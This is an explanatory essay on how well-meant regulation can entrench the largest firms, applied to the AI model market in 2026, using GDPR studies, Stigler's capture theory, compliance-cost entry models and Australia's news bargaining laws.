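# How well-meant regulation can strengthen the largest AI developers

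## What it means for a rule to entrench a firm

Laws that restrain large companies, or protect the public from them, can also make those companies harder to displace. Economists have studied this side effect since the 1960s, mostly in transport, energy, banking and the media, and critics of proposals to regulate artificial intelligence now often raise it.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force since March 2021, aimed to make Google and Meta pay publishers fairly for news. It provided for arbitration as a fallback, but only for platforms that the government formally designated. The government designated none, so both companies remained free to choose whom to pay. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022) lists 23 agreements by Google and 13 by Meta. Meta declined to deal with the broadcaster SBS and the news site The Conversation,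 and both said they got no explanation. According to the University of Sydney's *Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code* (2024), the code's most important flaw was that it unintentionally gave the platforms the power to define which outlets count as public interest journalism.

A rule entrenches the leading firms if it lastingly reduces the chance that rivals or new firms can take business from them. A large firm is not necessarily entrenched. One with half the market may keep its customers only until somebody makes a better product, and its high profits may attract competitors who make one sooner. A concentrated market, in which a few firms make most of the sales, does not prove that a rule caused the concentration, because some firms would have an advantage even without regulation. Training an advanced AI model costs a great deal before it brings in any revenue, and *The Concentration of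 Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that such fixed costs favour firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance.

An entrant is a firm trying to get into a market, and an incumbent is a firm already established there. A rule entrenches the incumbent if it leaves the entrant durably worse placed to compete with the incumbent than the entrant would be in the same market without the rule. A rule that burdens both firms but burdens the incumbent more does not entrench the incumbent.

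Entrenchment is hard to establish because nobody can observe the market without the rule. The Australian Treasury asked what would have happened without the News Media Bargaining Code, and answered partly from the submissions of publishers that had signed deals. It never saw the agreements, which were confidential. Its conclusion that few deals would have existed otherwise is plausible, but it concerns payments, not competition among publishers, which the Treasury treated as outside the Code's objective.

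Before-and-after figures are poor evidence that a rule entrenched large firms. The free-market R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* blames the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, for a fall in the number of community banks from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019. Small American banks had been disappearing for decades before the Act, so the fall alone does not measure the Act's effect.

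### Four routes to entrenchment

The most familiar way a rule can entrench a firm is through cost. If a rule requires the same audit or safety test of every firm, an entrant has fewer sales over which to spread the expense. A rule can therefore be expensive for an incumbent and still leave it better off against its challengers, because its advantage depends on how much more they pay relative to their sales.

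A rule can also deprive an entrant of an input, such as data, computing power or access to somebody else's model. Firms sometimes do this to each other on their own, a practice economists call foreclosure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as using control over a bottleneck to deny rivals what they need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models the AI version, in which a company sells access to its model, competes with the customers who build on it, and gives them worse terms than its own products get. The analysis assumes one dominant supplier, but business customers had three major ones to choose from in April 2026, so it probably overstates what any single company could do. Regulation can produce the same shortage even if nobody intends it, for instance by making data so expensive to license that only the richest developers can buy it.

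Dependence entrenches a firm more slowly. When a law moves money from an incumbent to publishers, artists or public bodies, the recipients acquire a stake in the incumbent's revenue, so a challenger who would shrink that revenue threatens them too. After Meta announced in 2024 that it would let its Australian news deals lapse, one publisher told a parliamentary committee that it would have to close titles, according to the Parliament of Australia's *News Media Bargaining Code*. The levy that Australia passed in August 2026 makes the link explicit. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the levy takes 2.5 per cent of local advertising revenue from four platform companies unless they strike deals with news businesses. This dependence gives the recipients a reason to defend the platforms against rivals, though it doesn't prove that they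 will.

The last route is privileged legal status, which can be a licence that newcomers cannot get, a quota, or a "grandfather clause" that excuses existing firms from a new requirement. George Stigler noted in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

### Who wants such rules, and who merely benefits

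Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but new firms would enter the industry to share it, so control over entry is worth more. The industry tends to get the rules it wants because producers are organised and well informed while consumers are neither, a point that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson.

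Stigler's worked example is state limits on truck weight. By 1930 trucks carried an estimated 4 per cent of intercity freight, and the railways had noticed the competition. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks were little threat to railways over long distances) and where the roads were better. That pattern fits a contest between interests, but it is not conclusive. A disinterested engineer would also consider the roads, and the three factors together account for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

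People now call this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. Capture by an industry also differs from capture by its largest members. In 1959, according to Stigler's figures, the smallest refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, and they can do better in politics than in the market.

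During the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States repealed much of its economic regulation of trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* asks how a theory built on the power of incumbents can explain the repeal of rules that were supposed to favour them.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, kept much of Stigler's account but separated the reasons for creating a rule from the way it is designed and run, which means a rule can entrench firms even if nobody wanted it to. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman held that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. For example, American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established companies can afford that proof far more easily than small innovators can. The with-and-without test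 applies equally to intended and unintended entrenchment. Intent matters more for the remedy, because a rule that favours incumbents by accident may need only a redesign, while incumbents will defend a rule they sought.

Many rules are supported both by people who believe in them and by people who profit from them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle gives the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competitors are closed one day a week. Yandle, then a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised to find companies worried that he might succeed in removing the costly rules that bound them. He thought that such coalitions do best when they address a real public concern.

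The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, and concludes that private governance may be preferable to regulation. The analogy alone doesn't support that conclusion, because such a coalition can form whether or not the Baptists are right about the harm. The comparison is also imperfect. Bootleggers ignore the closing law, but a large AI developer would have to obey a safety law, so it would gain only if the law hurt its competitors sufficiently more than it hurt the developer itself.

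Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper on business strategy in general, observed that raising a competitor's costs has advantages over undercutting its prices. The dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, and the strategy can work even if the rival stays in the market. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining. Higher wages raise every firm's costs, but they raise them more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, mechanised ones. Government standards can likewise burden small firms more than large ones.

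Suppose that a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by M. If the dominant firm keeps its output steady, the market price rises by

P = M / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × f))

where s is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and f measures how strongly the small firms expand when it does. The dominant firm comes out ahead if P is larger than the increase in its own average cost. Let s be one half, d be 1 and f be 2. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $5. If the same rule costs the dominant firm $3 a unit, it gains $2 on each unit it sells, while the small firms are $5 worse off on each of theirs. Now let customers be more willing to walk away, with d at 4. The price rises by only $2 and the dominant firm loses a dollar a unit on exactly the same rule.

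So it can be rational for a large firm to support a costly rule, depending on the market. But this calculation covers only costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs* that theory in this tradition has concentrated on such variable costs, whereas an audit or a safety report costs much the same no matter how many customers a developer has. A fixed cost does not affect the price until it drives a small firm out of the market or deters another from entering.

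### The AI market in late 2026

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google is also the leading search company and sells advertising and cloud computing. Microsoft runs a cloud business and a search engine, Amazon runs a cloud business, and Meta makes its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI developers, though "startup" no longer describes them well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the same company may therefore supply, invest in and compete with the same developer.

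The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 625, or 2,500. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the smallest firm closes and the largest takes its customers, the index rises to 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 3,000 corresponds to about three and a third firms. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

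On this scale the model market looks fairly open. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149 for July 2026, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal-sized firms, and reports 1,410 for cloud infrastructure. The first figure probably understates concentration in the whole model market because it comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many companies' models. Its customers can switch models easily, and people who go straight to ChatGPT or Google are missing from its data. Concentration is clearer further up the supply chain, where one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run the models.

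The index measures current market shares, but entrenchment concerns future ones. A market that scores 2,500 is not entrenched if its leader changes every year. The R Street Institute cites research in which the technical lead has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind.

But taking part is expensive. Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* lists the expenses as including chips, memory, networking, buildings, electricity, cooling, engineers and many repeated experiments. According to research that Akimitsu cites, the computation used in training has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. A better model also brings in the revenue that pays for the next one.

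Open-weight models offer a way around much of this. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so another firm can run and modify the model without paying for the original training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. The UK government's AI institute estimated it at four to seven months in August 2026, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports, and Epoch AI found six to seven months in October.

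A newcomer delayed by a few months still has a great deal it can sell. Cloutier and colleagues judge the recent open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The current version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Because the count covers published models and not sales, it shows how many people can build on somebody else's training run, but not how many of them are taking customers from the largest developers.

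## Compliance costs that do not shrink with the firm

A small company that adapts an open-weight model can start selling a product with very little money. If the law requires it to commission an audit, document its data and employ a compliance officer, complying may cost more than everything else it needs to get started.

Much of that compliance cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much a firm sells. This fixed part mainly affects whether a firm enters the market at all.

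### How a fixed cost keeps firms out

Suppose that a firm earns a margin of m on each unit, meaning the price minus the cost of producing that unit, and expects to sell q units. Entering the market costs K. Without any rule, the firm enters if its total margin covers that cost:

mq ≥ K, or q ≥ K / m

Now a rule adds a fixed compliance cost F. The firm enters only if

mq ≥ K + F, or q ≥ K / m + F / m

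To cover a fixed compliance cost F, a firm needs F/m in additional sales, where m is the share of each sales dollar it keeps after the costs that rise with sales. If F is $5 million, a firm that keeps 50 cents of each dollar needs another $10 million in sales, while one that keeps 10 cents needs another $50 million.

The $5 million is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year and 25 per cent for one that sells $20 million. Few companies have profit margins as high as 25 per cent. The large company also has to pay the $5 million, so it gains overall only if the competitors that the rule keeps out would have cost it more than that.

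Whether the same compliance cost protects the leading AI developers depends on who is likely to challenge them. The hypothetical firms below each keep half of their revenue and face the same $5 million cost.

| Entrant | Entry cost | Sales needed without the rule | Sales needed with the rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts an existing model | $2 million | $4 million | $14 million | 250% |
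| Trains a mid-sized model | $50 million | $100 million | $110 million | 10% |
| Trains a frontier model | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2.01 billion | 0.5% |

A fixed compliance cost F raises the cost of entry, K, by F divided by K. A developer that can raise $1 billion for a training run can raise another $5 million for compliance, so a rule of this size does almost nothing to protect one frontier developer from another. It burdens small developers and firms that adapt existing models. Some of those firms pay for access to a frontier developer's model, so if the rule drove them out, that developer would lose customers as well as competitors. A compliance cost of $200 million would give frontier developers more protection, because it would add 20 per cent to the cost of entering at the frontier. The case for worrying about AI safety laws therefore depends partly on how much they would cost.

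The timing of compliance costs also hurts newcomers, which often have to comply before they know whether anybody wants their product. If one launch in ten succeeds and every launch requires the $5 million, the successful one has to earn an extra $50 million to justify the risk. An incumbent already knows that its product sells. It has also already spent K, so it will stay in business as long as its margin covers F, while an entrant has to expect to cover both K and F before it enters.

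Compliance costs are rarely fixed in this strict sense, because a large firm has more data, products and countries to cover. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with Europe's privacy law at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. A large firm that pays about forty times as much but has a thousand times the sales still pays only about one twenty-fifth as much per dollar of sales. Very small firms may escape some of the cost, either because the law exempts them or because nobody checks whether they comply. The heaviest burden can then fall on mid-sized firms that have outgrown the exemption but still have too few customers to spread the cost across.

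### What privacy law cost firms of different sizes

Economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more closely than most rules of this kind. The European Union passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that target people in the EU and process their personal data, which includes IP addresses and cookie identifiers. Firms must record what they do with the data, assess the risks, report breaches, and let people see, correct or delete the data held on them.

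The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. A company with annual revenue of €10 million therefore risks a fine of twice that revenue, while one with €100 billion risks 4 per cent. Regulators need not impose the maximum, but the possibility alone gives a small firm reason to spend heavily on advice.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes interviews that Sirur and colleagues held with 12 practitioners. Compliance seemed "reasonable and doable" for large organisations, but smaller ones might lack the resources for the overhead. Twelve interviews can show why compliance is hard for a small firm, but not how large the disadvantage is.

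Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked for the cost of the GDPR in company accounts. Their main sample covers 276,638 firms with patents, all based outside the EU, between 2011 and 2020. They used trade data to calculate the share of each industry's output in each country that went to European consumers, then compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1 per cent. Their sales did not change, which suggests that they kept their European customers but spent more to serve them. Wage bills and "extra" expenses, the accounting category for non-recurring items, rose, while ordinary operating expenses did not change.

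From 2019 the loss of profit was no longer statistically significant. Frey and Presidente conclude that most of the cost was probably temporary, as one would expect if firms had to rebuild their computer systems once. This is less reassuring for a company founded later than for the firms in the sample, because the new company must build its own compliant systems from nothing and has no earlier profits to pay for them. However, it can also buy ready-made compliance tools that few firms sold in 2018.

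Frey and Presidente's evidence on firm size is mixed. When they sorted firms by sales, small and large ones did equally badly. When they sorted by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms, and when they sorted by total assets, only small firms had a statistically significant loss. As they warn, their database also over-represents large, old and productive companies. They nevertheless state in their abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden, a stronger claim than these results support.

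An early draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported that profits fell by 8 per cent across all the industries studied and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The published version finds no significant effect on profits across the full sample, so the 8 per cent figure should be disregarded.

Demirer and colleagues also studied the GDPR, using seven years of a global cloud-computing provider's records of how much data each customer stored and how much computation it ran. They compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms had cut their data storage by 26 per cent and their computation by 15 per cent relative to the US firms.

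They then used the same firms' responses to ordinary changes in cloud prices to estimate how much more expensive data would have had to become to cause cuts this large. The average was 22 per cent, ranging from 29 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms to 14 per cent for the largest fifth. The estimate assumes that European and American industries would otherwise have followed the same technological trend, which is plausible because they had done so before the law.

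The cost of each additional unit of data rose about twice as much for small firms as for large ones. This increase resembles the rise in marginal costs that Salop and Scheffman analysed, not the fixed cost in the entry model, and it adds to whatever disadvantage the fixed costs create.

The amounts are small, however. Data became 28 per cent more expensive for software firms, but they spend much more on computation than on storing data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 5.3 per cent. That combined cost is about 12 per cent of a software firm's spending, so its variable production costs rose by 0.62 per cent. The increase was 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. Scaled down in the same proportion, the gap between the smallest and largest firms would be roughly a third of 1 per cent of a software company's costs, which most competitors could survive.

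But the calculation leaves out fixed compliance costs, because they do not affect how much data a firm chooses to store. These fixed costs matter more to a firm deciding whether to enter than the costs Demirer and colleagues measured. The calculation also leaves out multinationals, including the largest technology companies.

Other research on entry found that the GDPR reduced investment in technology ventures, led existing apps to leave the market and discouraged developers from making new ones. These effects match the entry model's predictions. They don't show that the leading firms became safer from competition, because a count of apps gives a flashlight app the same weight as a serious rival to Google Maps.

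### Regulation and the supply of new firms

If compliance costs regularly keep new firms out, the industries where regulation grew fastest should have lost the most start-ups. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) tested this for the United States in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* New businesses fell from 13.7 per cent of American business establishments in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 financial crisis. Federal regulation grew over the same decades, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the decline.

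The study measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations. Software estimates how likely each passage is to concern each industry. Waste management, for example, has a regulation score more than ten times as high as that of courier services. The study compared these scores with the rates at which businesses opened and jobs were created and lost.

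The study found no significant relationship between regulation and the decline in start-ups. Start-ups had become rarer in lightly regulated industries as well as in heavily regulated ones. The result held when the analysis allowed for delayed effects, different groups of firms, and rules that applied to an industry's suppliers instead of the industry itself.

This is good evidence against the claim that the growth of federal regulation explains the decline of American entrepreneurship. It is weaker evidence against a claim about one expensive rule. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tried to estimate the net effect of all federal rules, and some of those rules help new firms. Antitrust law is meant to, and health insurance that people can keep when they leave a job makes it easier to start a company. Counting the word "must" also cannot distinguish a $500 form from a $5 million audit. And most new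 businesses, such as dry cleaners, were never going to threaten a dominant firm.

One of their examples shows how a rule can help an entrant win customers. Health regulation may make diners more willing to try a small restaurant they have never heard of, because they no longer have to judge the kitchen themselves. A credible safety certificate could do the same for an unknown AI company. The GDPR, by contrast, gave websites no simple way to tell that an unfamiliar supplier was safe, and it left them exposed if the supplier was not.

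### When customers look for legal safety

A rule can push customers towards large vendors even if it costs every vendor the same. Suppose a small vendor charges $20,000 less than a large one for an equally good service. The customer thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of legal trouble if it uses the small vendor, and a 1 per cent chance if it uses the large one. If that trouble would cost the customer $2 million, its expected loss is $60,000 with the small vendor and $20,000 with the large one. The $40,000 difference is more than the discount, so the customer chooses the large vendor.

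More generally, the customer switches if

(r₁ − r₂) × L > D

where r₁ and r₂ are the risks that it sees in the small and the large vendor, L is the loss if things go wrong, and D is the small vendor's discount. A higher fine raises L and so favours the large vendor. These are the customer's beliefs, which means that a small vendor can lose the sale even if it has complied perfectly. Checking a vendor also takes time and legal advice, and a customer can save both by using fewer vendors and choosing names that its lawyers already know.

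*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied websites making this kind of choice. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, measure audiences, host videos and connect to social media. A visitor's browser has to contact each vendor's domain, so software can detect which vendors a site uses. The researchers loaded the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France. They did this once in the two days before GDPR enforcement began and 13 more times by early December 2018.

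The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 one week after it, a fall of 15 per cent. About three quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline. Use of advertising vendors fell most, by 24 per cent.

Large vendors lost less than small ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all vendors rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Both values are very low for this index because the calculation treats all kinds of vendor as one market and most sites use many vendors at once. The index rose 25 per cent in advertising, from 348 to 436. It also rose in hosting, audience measurement and social media, but fell in a few small categories such as customer-service chat.

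Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6 per cent. Johnson and colleagues also found that sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and then dropped one of the two kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

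Google's main products still lost sites in that first week, and the proportion of sites that used Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent. But the law hurt competitors more, so Google and Facebook ended up with a larger share of a smaller market.

Consent requests were an obvious possible cause of the concentration. EU regulators wanted websites to ask visitors for permission before sharing their data and to list the companies that would receive it. Economists had predicted that this would favour famous companies, since people are more likely to agree to a name they recognise, and a site might drop obscure vendors to make its list less alarming. Johnson and colleagues compared the 14 per cent of sites that had installed a tool for cookie notices or consent with the rest. If consent requests had caused the concentration, it should have risen mainly at the sites with the tool, but the index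 rose by 25 points in both groups.

An August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites found that none named its vendors on the first consent screen, so the names can have put off few visitors. The software that recorded the sites' vendors never clicked on anything. It therefore recorded only vendors that the sites had loaded without waiting for permission, which means that the websites, rather than their visitors, had favoured the large vendors.

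This clears consent requests of blame only in the form they took in 2018. Many sites illegally loaded their vendors before the visitor answered, and most made it much easier to agree than to refuse. If regulators had required a real choice with the vendors' names clearly displayed, well-known companies might have gained from that too.

The websites' reasons for preferring Google are harder to establish. Johnson and colleagues, who could not see prices or service quality, suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or better compliance with the law. Fear of the law clearly influenced the decision to cut vendors. Concentration rose by 19 per cent among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6 per cent among the others. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European audiences. They had less to gain from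 European visitors, but a fine would still depend on their worldwide revenue.

None of this explains why a website owner worried about compliance would keep one vendor and drop another. In 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent choices. This made them more trouble to keep, but websites kept them anyway. Website owners may have felt safer with them, or their advertising may just have paid better.

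By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared. Sites used as many vendors as before the law, and the index for all vendors was within 1 per cent of its starting value. In advertising, however, sites still used 6 per cent fewer vendors, and the index was still 6 per cent higher. Not all the vendors that had lost out recovered. Only a third of the broken links came back by December, and most of the later growth came from sites connecting to other vendors that were already in business.

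A rise that fades within seven months is too brief to count as entrenchment. The advertising figures come closer to showing it, but a 6 per cent difference at the end of 2018 is a weak basis for claims about the market today.

Weak enforcement may explain why the effect faded. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but did not fine anyone in it until the end of 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. If sites had relaxed because nobody was punishing them, new pressure should have brought the effect back, and Johnson and colleagues found that it did. Vendor use fell and concentration rose when the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its consent system in autumn 2020, and again at a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021.

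The study has no control group. The GDPR covers any site that targets Europeans, and some sites changed how they treated everybody, so the researchers could not find websites unaffected by the law and had to compare the same sites before and after. This method works much better here than it did for American community banks, because so much of the change came within a few days of a known date. It is less reliable over several months, since vendor use was already growing by about 6 per cent a year. Peukert and colleagues separately analysed websites as American visitors saw them, and also found that concentration rose and that Google played the dominant role.

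Mobile apps did not follow the same pattern. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined tracking software in apps on the UK version of the Google Play Store and found that the law had no large effect on how tracking was distributed among companies. A few companies dominated, but many small ones had found niches. The study suggests that small trackers may benefit from getting less attention from the public and regulators. If so, a company that nobody inspects can avoid compliance costs that Google has to pay, an unintended effect that reduces the advantage fixed costs give to large firms.

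### Buying AI from a vendor that looks safe

Like a website that uses an advertising vendor, a bank that uses a vendor's AI model to assess loan applications will want evidence of legal compliance, but it usually can't examine the model itself. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this relationship with a mathematical model of one AI vendor and one business customer.

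The vendor first decides how open to inspection its product will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if the product meets a minimum standard of openness, such as having the documents that a procurement office or certifier requires. After buying, the customer decides how closely to monitor the product. A regulator can punish the vendor for harm only if somebody has produced usable evidence.

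The vendor meets only the minimum standard. After the sale, more openness would cost it money and help the regulator catch it. Its spending on safety depends on the chance of getting caught, which depends partly on the customer's monitoring. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

Lock-in makes this worse. Evidence of a fault is most useful to a customer that can credibly threaten to leave. If it could leave freely, it could recover a fraction δ of its losses when it had such evidence. With a switching cost of s it can recover only

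δ / (1 + s)

As the customer's switching cost rises, the customer monitors less, the regulator sees less evidence and the vendor spends less on safety. In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the risk of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces the risk to 27 per cent when the switching cost is 1, but only to 37 per cent when it is 9, although the paperwork is the same in both cases. Strong independent audits, which the vendor cannot control, reduce the risk to zero in the example.

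The model matters for competition because the sale depends on the vendor's documents, and the cost of producing them is largely fixed. If the model included a second vendor that was smaller and had a safer product but could not afford the documentation, a customer following the model's rule would reject it. The large vendor would win the contract because it could pay for the documents, and the rule would protect it without making anyone safer.

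Burnat and Davidson do not show this happening. Their model has only one vendor, so nobody in it can move from a small vendor to a large one. It takes switching costs as given, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data. They propose testing the argument with records of companies changing AI providers or putting contracts out to tender again.

The effect could also last longer in AI than it did in the case Johnson and colleagues studied, because switching suppliers can be harder. Websites added new vendors within months of dropping old ones. A company that has fine-tuned a model, written its prompts around it and connected it to its own software has more to rebuild, so a choice made during a legal scare could outlast the scare. Developers who reach models through OpenRouter, however, can change supplier with little effort, so a small vendor that loses them in the first week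 of a new law could still win them back.

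## Laws that make platforms pay for news

Most compliance costs fall on large and small firms alike, but Australia and Canada have passed laws that require only a few of the largest platforms to pay news publishers. Critics often cite these laws as regulation that protects incumbents, although a burden that only the leading firms carry should make those firms easier to challenge.

The criticism conflates two markets. Established publishers compete with small and new ones for readers and reporters in the news market, while Google and Meta are the incumbents in search, social media and online advertising. A law can entrench firms in one of these markets without entrenching those in the other.

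### How the Australian code worked

Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code on 25 February 2021. The code required any platform the government designated to negotiate with registered news businesses and, if they could not agree on a price, to go to final-offer arbitration. The government designated neither Google nor Facebook (now Meta), so the code never made payment compulsory for them, although The Star's *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code* (2021) reported that it would.

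In this kind of arbitration, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Suppose a publisher asks for A$50 million, the platform offers A$10 million, and the arbitrator thinks A$25 million is fair. The platform's offer is closer, so the publisher gets A$10 million. It would have won if it had asked for A$35 million. Extreme figures tend to lose, so the prospect of arbitration should push both sides towards a sensible price beforehand.

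Australia never applied its news bargaining code to any platform. Google and Meta avoided designation by signing private deals, as the government wanted. When the code passed, the Treasury Ministers said that it encouraged negotiations outside the code, and they welcomed both companies' progress.

How much a platform will pay to avoid designation depends on its alternatives. Let p be the chance that the government designates a platform that refuses to sign deals. Let A be what arbitration would then cost the platform, and W the profit it would lose if it removed news instead. After designation it would choose the cheaper of the two, so the most it will pay beforehand is

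p × min(A, W)

If p is one half and A is A$100 million, a search engine that would lose A$300 million by removing news will pay up to A$50 million. A social network that would lose only A$20 million will pay up to A$10 million. These numbers are invented, but a search engine does have more to lose by removing news, because people expect it to find everything, whereas they visit Facebook mainly for reasons other than news.

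Facebook had blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, so the government knew it might stop carrying news. In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, the opposition senator Henderson (2026) called Meta's 2024 decision to let its deals lapse a breach of the law. That seems inconsistent with the code, which placed no duty to renew on platforms the government had not designated. Henderson also described a possible fix, favoured by Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, in which Parliament could have deemed a platform to be publishing news whether or not it was.

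Without such a change, designation would probably have achieved little. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) acknowledges that a platform could escape its obligations under the code by removing news. Google kept making deals with publishers, but on a smaller scale. A critic quoted by PIJI, an Australian journalism research group, described Google's current deals as short renewals on reduced terms with publishers it already knew.

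### Who got the Australian money

The contracts were secret, and publishers did not have to disclose how they spent the money, so every total is an estimate. Henderson put the deals at about A$250 million a year. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the lifestyle site Man of Many, put them at A$200 million to A$250 million in AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive amendments won't flow to independent publishers* (2026). He said 60 to 70 per cent went to three companies (News Corp Australia, Nine Entertainment and Seven West Media), which would be A$120 million to A$175 million a year.

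Purcell had an interest in the argument, since Man of Many spent about 18 months on registration and got no deal. But some small publishers did get paid. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (2026) report that one of the roughly 36 agreements covered 24 smaller publishers. Negotiating as a group gave them access to a platform that might not have dealt with them individually. Meta turned away other publishers, including SBS and The Conversation.

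Registration was another obstacle. The media regulator, ACMA, removed Man of Many from its register in January 2026, saying that its coverage of products, cars, sport and lifestyle was not "core news content". Purcell said the site had not changed what it published. Two other independent publishers, Broadsheet Media and Urban List, reportedly lost their registration the same day.

Purcell also pointed out that ACMA's register lists fewer than 100 news corporations, while its own survey of media diversity counts 2,864 professional news outlets. The comparison exaggerates the exclusion, because one registered corporation can own dozens of outlets, but many publishers could still be unregistered.

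### The 2026 News Bargaining Incentive

Australia responded to Meta's exit with a charge that platforms owe whether or not they carry news. Parliament passed the charge, called the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026. It applies to corporate groups that earn more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue from large search or social media services. A social media service counts as large if it averages more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, and a search service if it averages more than 10 million. The government expects the charge to apply to Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn.

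The rate is 2.75 per cent of Australian digital advertising revenue. Stan and several other reports gave 2.5 per cent, the rate in the bill the government introduced. According to CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), the rate rose from 2.25 per cent in the April draft to 2.5, and a last-minute amendment raised it to 2.75. The law firm JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) and the tax researcher Fahey's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* (2026) confirm the final figure.

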